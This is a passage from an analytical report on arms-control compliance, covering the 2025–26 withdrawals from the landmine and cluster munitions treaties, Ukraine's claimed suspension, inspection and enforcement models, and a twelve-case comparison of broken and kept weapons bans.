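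No sixth state had followed by 3 December 2026, when Global Rift counted 162 remaining members. Lithuania is still the only state to have left the cluster munitions convention. In October 2026 its parliament also voted 106 to 18, at first reading, to lift a constitutional ban on weapons of mass destruction on its territory, which could allow allied nuclear weapons there. Xinhua's *Lithuania's parliament backs lifting constitutional ban on weapons of mass destruction* (2026) reported that the final vote should take place on 12 January.

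### The case against leaving

Supporters of the landmine treaty fear that each exit makes the next one easier. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), which helped found the campaign for the ban, at least 22 members and more than 100 Nobel laureates objected to the five withdrawals, and at least 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against them. In a separate account (2025), the group reported that at least 47 countries had condemned Lithuania's exit from the cluster convention, but Lithuania and its neighbours still left the landmine treaty a few months later.

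The order of the exits doesn't prove that one caused the next, because all five states were reacting to the same war. Ukraine is better evidence that withdrawals influence other states, because its government cited its neighbours' exits to justify setting the treaty aside. The United States, which is outside the treaty, also loosened its rules. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reported that on 2 December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded limits from 2022 and let commanders use some banned types of mine anywhere in the world.

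Critics also doubt that the mines have much military value. A 1996 study for the Red Cross by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, examined 26 conflicts and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. The five governments make a smaller claim, that the mines would help slow an attacker when used with anti-tank mines, barriers and artillery. Anti-personnel mines can help by making it dangerous for soldiers to clear the anti-tank mines by hand.

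Russian minefields did much to stall Ukraine's 2023 offensive. But they held large numbers of anti-tank mines as well as anti-personnel mines, and drones and artillery covered them, so the battle does not show how much the anti-personnel mines added. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that mass use of anti-personnel mines has given Russia an "asymmetric advantage". Lithuania's military case for cluster munitions seems weaker, since it described them as critical to its defence but had never owned any. Human Rights Watch (2025) found little evidence that the eastern NATO states outside the cluster convention had large stocks, or the doctrine and training to use them.

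The harm to civilians is easier to measure. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). At least 84 per cent were civilians. Lithuania has promised to fence, mark and record its minefields and to clear them when the fighting stops. These measures would reduce the harm, but a retreating army may not be able to carry them out.

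### Ukraine's claim to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave the landmine treaty as its neighbours had, because it was already at war and, under the treaty's terms, its exit could take effect only after the war. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced on 29 June 2025 that Ukraine would leave, but parliament instead voted to suspend its participation until Russia's aggression ends, with 299 deputies in favour (Bereziuk, *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*). Human Rights Watch (2025) noted that the law passed within days and without public consultation. In its formal notice, Ukraine gave 17 July as the starting date and cited only the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the general rulebook for agreements between states (United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2025).

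The landmine treaty does not mention suspension, so Ukraine's draft law relies on article 62 of the Vienna Convention, under which a state may leave or suspend a treaty if circumstances essential to its consent have fundamentally changed. Ukraine argues that it joined the landmine treaty trusting the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against it. It says that it could not have foreseen a Russian invasion, and that the invasion removed the basis of its consent.

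Human Rights Watch (2025) answers in a September legal paper that members accepted the ban "under any circumstances", which includes war. Ukraine could have expected some war, though it may not have expected this one, and the treaty exists to govern conduct in wars. The group also points to article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which sets aside questions that arise from the outbreak of hostilities between states, so article 62 does not cover Ukraine's case.

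The landmine treaty's own exit clause is a stronger objection to suspension than Article 73, which removes the rule that Ukraine relied on but does not itself forbid suspension. The treaty's drafters considered a member that wanted to leave in the middle of a war and decided to hold it to the ban until the war was over. That clause would achieve nothing if the same member could suspend the treaty at will.

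Russia's use of mines does not release Ukraine from the landmine treaty either. Russia never joined the treaty, so it cannot have breached it. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* adds that even if Russia were a member, the law of treaties would not let Ukraine stop complying with a humanitarian treaty because Russia had breached it. The landmine treaty thus excludes the reciprocity that many states kept through their reservations to the Geneva Protocol. Poland gave a closely related reason for leaving, that it feared an enemy would exploit its restraint.

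Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the members that filed formal objections, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. In December 2025 the members together affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. They called on Ukraine to "further engage" with them but imposed no penalty. Many of these governments support Ukraine against Russia, which probably explains the mild wording.

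The suspension is therefore not a withdrawal, and Ukraine's conduct counts as defection. As of August 2026 Ukraine had not given notice of withdrawal. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* accuses the country of the most serious violations in the treaty's history for using, producing and stockpiling mines, while noting that Russia has used far more. Some of the conduct may also predate Ukraine's claim to have suspended the treaty, because it was already investigating reports that its forces had fired mines around the city of Izium in 2022. But Ukraine announced its decision and defended it in public, whereas the Soviet Union kept its germ weapons secret.

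### What separates leavers from cheats

| State | Was the feared rival bound? | Could the state hide the weapon? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, battleships | Yes | Not at the size it wanted | Left |
| Soviet Union, germ weapons | Yes | Yes, inside civilian industry | Stayed and cheated |
| Russia, medium-range missiles | The United States was; China was not | For some years | Cheated, according to NATO governments |
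| United States, medium-range missiles | Russia was, but the United States said it was cheating; China was not | Hardly | Left |
| Five European states, landmines | No | Not on the scale they planned | Left |
| Ukraine, landmines | No | Not for long in a war | Claimed a suspension |

A growing threat seems to make a state want to escape a ban, but it does not determine whether the state cheats or leaves. The Soviet Union and Lithuania both feared a hostile power, but the Soviet Union cheated and Lithuania left. Having a rival outside the treaty does not determine the choice either. Japan left limits that its rivals were keeping, and Russia apparently cheated although China was free to build the same missiles.

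A rival's membership changes what a state can gain by cheating in secret. The Soviet Union kept germ weapons while the United States, a fellow member, had given them up, and discovery might have ended that advantage. Finland lost no such advantage by leaving the mine ban treaty, because Russia would not have given up its mines even if Finland had stayed.

Visibility explains more of the cases in the table. Landmines work partly because the enemy knows about them, since an army that expects a minefield must slow down or go round it. Lithuania gave deterrence as one of its reasons for leaving the mine ban, and a secret stock of mines would deter nobody. Mines would also be hard to keep secret, because too many people would notice a government training conscripts to lay them and choosing the ground. Germ weapons offered surprise, and a factory that looked ordinary could hide them.

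Voters and allies probably mattered too, though the evidence is less direct. The five European states had parliaments that could debate an exit, and Finland's approved it by a large majority. Foreign troops also help defend these states. Canada, which leads the NATO brigade in Latvia, and Germany, which has stationed one in Lithuania, both belong to the landmine treaty. A hidden stock of mines would have embarrassed those allies and risked their protection, which mattered more than the mines. The open exits are consistent with Morrow's finding that democracies are more likely to keep treaties they have ratified. But Japan's government in 1934 answered more to its officers than to its voters, and Japan still left openly.

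The comparison is biased because every withdrawal is public, while secret breaches are recorded only if someone discovers them. Some governments that seem to be keeping a ban may be hiding a weapon, and one of them might be a democracy.

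## Do inspection and punishment stop states from cheating?

A government that thinks it can hide a weapon may still decide that cheating would cost more than it gains. Inspectors raise the chance of discovery, and other states can threaten to punish what the inspectors find. A simple inequality sets out the choice. A state gains by cheating when:

> expected benefit > (chance of detection in time × chance that others act × cost they impose) + expected loss if rivals copy the breach

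The three terms in brackets are multiplied together, so if one is close to zero, the threat of punishment is too. For example, even excellent inspectors won't deter cheating if no government will act on their findings.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Peacetime | A war going badly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of detection in time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that others act | 0.4 | 0.4 |
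| Cost they impose | 40 | 40 |
| Expected loss if rivals copy the breach | 4 | 4 |
| Total expected loss | 12 | 12 |
| Better choice for the state | Keep the ban | Cheat |

In peacetime, the state expects to lose 8 from punishment, which is a 0.5 chance of detection times a 0.4 chance that other states act times a loss of 40. Copying by rivals adds 4, and the total of 12 exceeds the benefit of 10, so the state keeps the ban. If it then goes to war and pressure from a stalled front triples the weapon's value to 30, the state gains by breaking the same treaty. Better inspection alone would not change that, because even certain detection raises the expected loss only to 20. To deter the state, other states would also have to be more than 65 per cent likely to act.

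War can also change the other terms. Governments that feared an Iranian victory did little about Iraq's use of gas, so the chance that others would act was low. Iran could barely retaliate with gas, so the loss from copying was low too. If the loss from copying falls to zero in the peacetime column, the total drops to 8 and the state cheats even without a war.

A ban on possessing a weapon can reduce what a violator loses when others respond in kind. Zanders and French (1999), in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, point out that members give up both retaliation in kind and the threat of it, so a single violator gains a lopsided advantage, which grows as more states in the region join. They also expect the political consequences of defying the ban to become more serious as it spreads, which would discourage cheating. Under the Geneva Protocol, by contrast, states could keep gas,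 so an enemy's stockpile could provide much of the deterrence.

Governments don't have exact figures like these, and a leader who expects to lose power soon may ignore any later consequences. The inequality is mainly useful for showing what a treaty can influence. Treaty drafters can improve detection and agree on penalties, but they have almost no control over how badly a future government will want the weapon.

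### Why detection has to come early

Detection is timely only if other states can respond before the violator has a usable advantage, which depends on breakout time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a hidden programme, and that other governments need three months to organise a response. A state that needs twelve months to build its weapon must hide the programme for the first nine, and inspectors have a 61 per cent chance of finding it in that time. If the state needs six months, the chance is 27 per cent. If it needs two, even immediate detection would leave too little time to respond.

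With the other peacetime figures unchanged, the expected loss is 13.8 for a state with a breakout time of twelve months, 8.3 for one with six months and 4 for one with two. If cheating brings a benefit of 10, only the first state is deterred. Long breakout times made battleships fairly easy to limit, whereas the Soviet Union's standby germ factories kept its breakout time short.

Daley (2026) makes the same distinction in *Proving the Negative*, an article on monitoring the training of AI systems. He writes that discovery after the decisive step gives other states "information, not a warning".

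North Korea's nuclear programme shows that inspection can expose cheating without stopping it. International inspectors found violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the early 1990s, which led to UN action and a 1994 deal with the United States. North Korea still left the treaty in 2003 and later built nuclear weapons. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* counts the exposure as a success because neither the treaty nor its inspectorate was designed to enforce compliance. That is a fair defence of the inspectors. The main failure was in the response, since their warning came years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

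The prospect of being caught late can still deter a government that expects years of sanctions. But other states may be more cautious about punishing it by then, because it would already have the weapon.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Rivals usually refuse very strict inspection, even though it could help detect cheating early. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they refuse because inspectors who can see that a base contains no banned weapons can also see how to attack it. States spent about 2.2 per cent of world output on their armed forces in 2016, and two rivals could both save money by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can always prove its honesty by letting in enough inspectors.

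Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Without inspectors, a deal between them can last only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total the deal saves the two states, G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of arming, and δ, a little below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the most the cheating state can lose when the other state finds out and ends the deal, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

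If spying cannot make τ high enough, the state has to admit inspectors. Inspection must then reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned by attacking or building up its own forces. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

In the model, two states could always make a deal if inspection revealed only whether they were complying, however tempting the weapon and however short the breakout time. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of a breach at once and be no worse off than without the deal, and both sides would save money until then. Under the simple inequality, by contrast, a short breakout time can defeat a treaty. The model's result depends on the watching state still being able to respond to a breach, and a state that has destroyed its own stocks under a possession ban may no longer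 be able to. The model also covers only the period before a war, so it is little help in judging whether a ban will survive one.

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq after 1991. Iraq had stopped its banned programmes by 1996 at the latest, but it went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had reason to search them, but a search would also have shown his enemies how he was guarded. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. He had reason to fear exposure, since the United States was encouraging coups against him and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide.

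Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq War would not have happened without this conflict between openness and security. That goes further than the evidence, because an American government that had spent years trying to remove Saddam might have invaded even after a clean inspection report. But the case shows that a state can obstruct inspectors without having the weapon they are looking for.

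Britain had a similar worry in the early 1930s, when governments were discussing limits on armies and air forces. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen. A minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government thought France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it if this became known. Limits on battleships did not raise the problem, because spies and newspapers could follow battleship construction without entering the yard.

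American negotiators first proposed that the 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union allow inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American weapons factories. The two governments settled for less access and a sensor at a factory exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Both accepted that some cheating might go unnoticed.

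Compromises over inspection are political as well as technical. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismologists. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors could solve the problem by reporting only whether a state is complying. That works only if the inspected state believes that its enemies have no agents on the team, and Iraq had good reason to doubt this.

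### When civilian and military uses look alike

Some weapons are harder to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost every military technology has civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. The paper distinguishes two features of a technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will see.

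| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Possible with close inspection: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Possible with spying or limited visits: warships, aircraft, tanks | Worst prospects: drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since the 1950s |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States still let international inspectors into their plants because the plants are separate from the rest of the economy and inspecting them reveals little about other military forces. Civilian and military uses of biotechnology are just as hard to tell apart, but medicine, farming and food production all use it, so a thorough inspection would expose many firms' trade secrets. Chemical technology falls between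 the two, since few soldiers handle gas but much of industry depends on chemicals. Industrial firms pressed for limits on the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections to protect their secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe's most detailed case of failed arms control is anti-satellite weapons. In the 1960s the United States could tell what most Soviet satellites were for. In the 1970s crewed missions turned to space stations, so civilian spacecraft commonly approached and docked with one another. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks on a ban in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Two more rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed, because by then each side used satellites for so much of its military work that inspection would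 have revealed too much.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. Five were in the group worst suited to arms control for at least part of their history, and biotechnology is the only one that a treaty limited while it was in that group. This exception supports their argument, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

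Vaynman and Volpe's method has some weaknesses. They graded the technologies themselves, knowing which had treaties, and five is a small group. But they published their criteria, and they left out components such as microprocessors, which no treaty limits, even though including them would have made the theory look stronger. Politics also interfered with the anti-satellite talks, since relations between the United States and the Soviet Union collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the dispute over the shuttle had already stalled the talks.

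The theory is better at explaining which agreements states reach than which ones they keep. The treaty banning chemical weapons provides for inspections, which is consistent with the theory, but Syria used chemical weapons hundreds of times after joining it.

For technologies in the worst group, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own. They acknowledge that under such a use ban, other states can respond only after the damage is done.

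### What other governments do after detection

In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article called *After Detection—What?*. The record since then suggests that what happens after a breach is detected depends heavily on its size and on who committed it.

Small breaches have usually led to talks, whatever the treaty prescribes. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a little uranium without telling international inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board criticised South Korea but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. Libya, Russia and the United States all missed the final April 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, and the other treaty members let them finish late under continued inspection. Libya lacked a great power's influence, so the mild response probably had more to do with the kind of breach than with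 which states committed it.

Large breaches have more often triggered formal enforcement. When inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported it to the Security Council, which had already imposed sanctions and disarmament on Iraq. But Iraq had just lost a war and had no protector. The Soviet Union's germ weapons programme, a far larger breach of another treaty, drew private protests after Biopreparat was exposed. Russia later used its veto to shield Syria. The five permanent members of the Security Council can block penalties against themselves and their allies, so their chance of punishment through the UN is almost zero. Governments can still act outside the Council, as the United States did when it launched missile strikes on Syria.

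*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines why deterrence failed in four cases: German rearmament after the First World War, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke a 1972 treaty on missile defences, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea's nuclear programme. Its main finding is that the violator usually cared more than the enforcers did. Germany wanted to recover its strength, while Britain and France were tired of policing it by 1927. Saddam and Kim Jong Il believed their regimes were at stake, while several Security Council members wanted to resume trade with Iraq.

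The Krasnoyarsk radar was the only one of the four breaches to end peacefully. The Soviet Union gave way after the United States had demanded the radar's removal for more than six years, though it might have held out longer without Mikhail Gorbachev. The case also shows that detection alone can do little to prevent cheating. A radar of that size was almost impossible to hide, but the Soviet leaders built it anyway because they expected a response they could tolerate.

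Koch and colleagues conclude that the threat of military action is often the most effective pressure on a determined violator, but their own cases suggest that it is risky. The threat of occupation worked on Germany for a while, though it may have deepened German resentment, and they judge that the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 did more harm than good.

They also admit that all four cases are violations, so the study cannot show how often inspection and threats persuade a state not to cheat in the first place. Their claim that authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat is weak for the same reason. To test it, they would need to compare authoritarian governments that cheated with those that complied. Germany was also a democracy for most of the period they studied.

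### How many agreements have inspectors

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by type of oversight. It ranks independent checks on what states do highest, followed by reliance on states' own reports, and then provisions that only let members raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, has no oversight. (A heading in the article mistakenly applies this figure to weapons.) The article counts 17 new agreements with independent checks in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

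The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026, so its categories are best treated as preliminary. It gives a minor regional agreement the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also does not compare how well states complied with inspected and uninspected agreements, so it cannot show that oversight works.

Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a political choice, and sometimes it is, but Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that states also leave out inspectors when they can watch each other without them. The naval treaties of the 1920s had no inspectors because spies could count battleships. The first American–Soviet agreement limiting nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites. Wan and colleagues list the talks that produced it among the achievements of independent inspection, though no independent body did the checking. States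 may therefore watch each other closely under an agreement with no formal oversight, and only some of the 40 per cent of agreements without it depend entirely on trust.

### Managing disputes instead of punishing

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that most failures to keep treaties are not calculated cheating. A treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or skill to do what it promised, or the change may take longer than the drafters expected. They add that states rarely use sanctions because they are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value. They would instead rely on discussion, technical help and openness, and treat a breach as a problem for the members to solve together.

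Chayes and Chayes reject strict compliance as the standard for treaties. Drivers on American motorways commonly go about ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police tolerate it as long as the roads stay reasonably safe. Similarly, a treaty needs a level of compliance that its members can accept. They expect that level to be much stricter for security treaties because the stakes are higher.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly keep their treaties without much threat of punishment, but think this is because most treaties require little of them. They compare this to a school that cuts its orchestra's rehearsals and finds that the players make no more mistakes than before. The school concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra has switched to easier music.

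A treaty is more demanding the further it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In an illustrative model of two countries cutting tariffs, a 5 per cent cut lasts if each country can punish cheating for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, and even the threat of punishing forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. As the cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so a more ambitious agreement needs a stronger threat of punishment.

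Cold War arms control seems to support Downs and colleagues. The 1972 agreement froze missile launchers at roughly the numbers the two powers already had or were building. Its successor, SALT II, let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The deeper cuts of the late 1980s and early 1990s are a problem for their argument, because the treaties requiring them had no strong provisions for punishment. They reply that the Soviet system that had built those weapons was disappearing, so the cuts were smaller than they looked. That may be right, but it comes close to explaining away the most important counterexample.

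Some researchers cite the naval treaties as an example of deliberate cheating, since Japan understated the size of its cruisers and two American aircraft carriers exceeded their limit by nearly a tenth. Coe and Vaynman are less worried by the same evidence. British officials knew that spies might miss a small excess, but they accepted that risk because a large one would be noticed.

Each approach fits some real breaches of weapons bans. Libya, Russia and the United States were late in destroying chemical weapons they had declared, and patience was a sensible response. Patience would not have stopped Biopreparat, whose managers understood the rules and had ample money.

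The Chemical Weapons Convention is also a difficult case for Downs and colleagues, because it led eight states to declare their stocks and begin destroying them with little threat of punishment. But part of this compliance required little change, since the US Congress had already ordered the army in 1985 to destroy its older gas shells, eight years before the convention opened for signature.

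## Which conditions recur across the cases, and how well do they predict?

A government weighing a breach knows roughly what it hopes to gain and what it fears. An outsider trying to foresee the breach has to look for signs of those hopes and fears. Seven conditions come up repeatedly in the cases of broken bans:

1. High expected gain under pressure: the government thinks the weapon would help it greatly against an enemy, a rival or a revolt.
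2. An opponent unable to reply: the other side cannot soon answer in kind or with something worse.
3. An institutional advocate: a programme exists, and somebody inside the state gains from it and argues for it.
4. Civilian cover or deniability: the weapon or its factory can pass for something lawful, or the state can plausibly blame somebody else.
5. Belief that the rival is cheating.
6. A protector or a low expected penalty: no outside state seems likely to impose a serious cost.
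7. An unclear rule: the wording leaves room to argue that the act is allowed.

A condition present in every breach doesn't predict breaches if it is just as common where bans held. A fair test compares breaches with cases in which a state held back under strain or gave up the weapon. Most well-documented cases of restraint involve gas or germ weapons, but one involves lasers.

### The ban on blinding lasers

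The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind people who are looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. It does not forbid states to own such weapons, so it is mainly a use ban.

*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports that Sweden and Switzerland first proposed a rule on blinding lasers in 1986, when most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. By spring 1995 a Chinese company, Norinco, was offering a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising that it would injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army had a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch reported that American military lawyers considered deliberate blinding legal, and in the last preparatory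 talks the United States alone opposed any new protocol. It changed its policy on 1 September 1995, and governments adopted the ban six weeks later.

The usual explanation for the success of the ban on blinding lasers is that armies gave up little. The legal scholar Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, points out that armies may still use lasers to aim and measure distance, even if they sometimes blind people by accident. Lasers that dazzle temporarily can often do the same job as lasers that blind. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, also credit the ban's narrow scope.

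Evidence from 1995 partly supports this. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser that October, and The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported that its civilian leaders thought the weapon had little real value. The laser also needed a backpack so heavy that the soldier could carry nothing else. But little more than a month earlier, the army had awarded the first production contract in a programme expected to be worth $250 million, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* quotes a report's forecast that blinding weapons would injure the eyes of many unprotected Western soldiers. Some officers evidently thought they were giving up something useful. Human rights groups and 51 members of Congress were also pressing for a ban, so the weapon's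 modest value may be only part of why the Pentagon gave way.

The ban on blinding lasers had 111 parties by March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no member had broken it. Ukraine has since accused Russian-backed forces of using blinding lasers, and DSIAC's *Russia Reportedly Tests Prohibited Blinding Laser Weaponry in Donbas* (2018) lists at least six Ukrainian servicemen with serious eye injuries. Three of them had been looking through binoculars or monoculars, which concentrate laser light. The protocol does not cover blinding through such optics. An ordinary rangefinder could have caused such injuries, and the claims lacked independent confirmation.

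Scharre and Lamberth treat the ban on blinding lasers as a model of simplicity, but Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) called the line between dazzling and blinding lasers "disconcertingly unclear". The problem may grow because some armies now use lasers against drones, as Chapple reports in *Magic Bullet?*. *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) examines a new Chinese laser under the ban.

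### Twelve cases scored

The table scores six breaches and six cases of restraint on the seven conditions. A question mark means that historians or governments dispute the point, or that the evidence is thin.

| Case | High gain | No reply | Advocate | Cover | Rival cheating | Low penalty | Unclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban broken** | | | | | | | |
| Germany, chlorine, 1915 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No? | Yes? | Yes? |
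| Italy, gas in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Iraq, gas against Iran, 1983–88 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | Yes | No |
| Syria, chlorine, 2014–18 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Soviet Union, germ weapons, from 1971 | Yes? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | No |
| South Africa, Project Coast, from 1981 | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No? | No |
| **State held back or gave the weapon up** | | | | | | | |
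| Britain, gas against Germany, 1944 | No? | No | No | No | No | Yes? | No |
| Germany, gas, 1945 | Yes? | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| United States, gas against Japan, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes? | Yes | No |
| Iraq, gas against the coalition, 1991 | Yes? | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| United States, germ weapons, 1969 | No? | No | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes | No |
| United States, blinding lasers, 1995 | No? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes? |

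Two of the American cases do not test a treaty, because in 1945 only Roosevelt's pledge restrained the use of gas, and in 1969 no treaty yet banned possessing germ weapons. The score for Japan's "cheating" reflects its use of gas in China, although it had never joined the Geneva Protocol. The Soviet Union scores "No" on whether its opponent was unable to reply, because the United States had nuclear weapons and could have rebuilt its germ programme.

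| Condition | Present in breaches (of 6) | Present where the state held back (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| High gain | 6 | 3 |
| No reply | 5 | 1 |
| Advocate | 6 | 4 |
| Cover | 4 | 2 |
| Rival cheating | 2 | 1 |
| Low penalty | 5 | 4 |
| Unclear rule | 1 | 1 |

Nearly every breach involved institutional advocates and low penalties, but both were also common where states held back. An advocate is close to a precondition, since a state with no weapons programme has nothing to use, but many states have programmes with loyal supporters. Low penalties are little help in predicting whether a powerful state will break a ban, because powerful states can rarely expect outside punishment whatever they do.

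The opponent's inability to retaliate best distinguishes the breaches from the cases of restraint. States expected a high gain in every breach, but also in half the cases of restraint, so pressure alone predicts breaches poorly.

The table is a weak test of whether unclear rules are more likely to be broken, because eight of its twelve cases concern gas, which has been under a simple ban since 1925. Scharre and Lamberth argue that complete bans last better than rules that allow some uses of a weapon. The limits on submarines and on bombing cities both had exceptions, and both collapsed in the Second World War. Adding those two cases to the table would make complicated rules look more likely to fail than they do here.

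A combination of conditions predicts better than any single one. All six breaches combined a high expected gain with either good cover or an opponent unable to reply. Only one of the six cases of restraint did, so the combination sorts eleven of the twelve cases correctly.

The United States in 1945 is the exception. Its scores match Italy's in 1935 except that the United States had more reason to think its enemy had used gas, yet Italy used gas and the United States did not. The seven conditions leave out Roosevelt's public pledge, which Admiral Leahy thought had settled the matter. They also leave out the type of government, although Morrow found that ratified treaties restrain democracies more than other states. The test lasted less than three months because Japan surrendered.

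Koch and colleagues suggest that coercion is another missing condition, because governments are more likely to break agreements they were forced to accept. Syria fits, since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid an American attack. Iraq after 1991 fits less well because, although it obstructed inspectors for years, it had ended its banned programmes by 1996.

### Use in war and secret programmes in peacetime

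In all four wartime breaches, the enemy could not retaliate in kind for at least some months, while in three of the four wartime cases of restraint it could. Being able to deny an attack mattered less, since Germany attacked openly in 1915 and Italy's denials were not very believable. Deniability may affect the choice of weapon more than the decision to break the ban, as it did when Syria turned mainly to chlorine.

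A rival's ability to reply restrains a secret programme much less, because nobody can reply to a weapon they do not know about. Having an advocate and a possible civilian disguise does not separate the secret breaches from the programmes that stopped. The Soviet Union and South Africa had both, but the American germ and laser programmes also had advocates and could have hidden behind lawful work. In the table, only expected gain and belief that the rival is cheating separate the two secret breaches from the two American decisions to stop, and five of the eight scores for those conditions are disputed. The conditions therefore predict secret programmes less well than use in war.

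Poor Toulabi's larger study of chemical and biological programmes uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions and allows several routes to the same result. Three routes account for twelve of the fourteen times a state started a chemical programme. Eight of the states had a long-standing rival with chemical weapons. Four, including Chile, Rhodesia and South Africa, faced serious unrest at home before the chemical convention existed. Israel and Libya were also seeking nuclear weapons. Five of the seven biological programmes began when a rival already had biological weapons and there was little unrest at home.

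A rival that has the weapon gives a state a reason to acquire it, while an enemy without it is the safest target. Iraq, for example, started its programme while it had a chemically armed rival, then used gas on Iran, which had almost no chemical weapons. Poor Toulabi adds that Iraq and Syria both began their programmes with foreign threats in mind and later used the weapons on people at home.

His results are better evidence of why states want these weapons than of why they break bans. Every chemical programme on his list began before the 1993 convention, when no treaty forbade having the weapons. The list also leaves out the Soviet programme, which dates from 1928.

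The same study suggests that restraint needs its own explanation. In none of Poor Toulabi's models did the reverse of the conditions that led states to start a programme also explain why states gave one up. Ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention was enough by itself to explain why five states gave up their stocks, and a change of regime explained another four. South Africa's white government, for example, did not want its successors to inherit the weapons. It had ratified the germ weapons ban in 1975, six years before Project Coast began, so ratification alone had not prevented the programme.

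### How far twelve cases can predict

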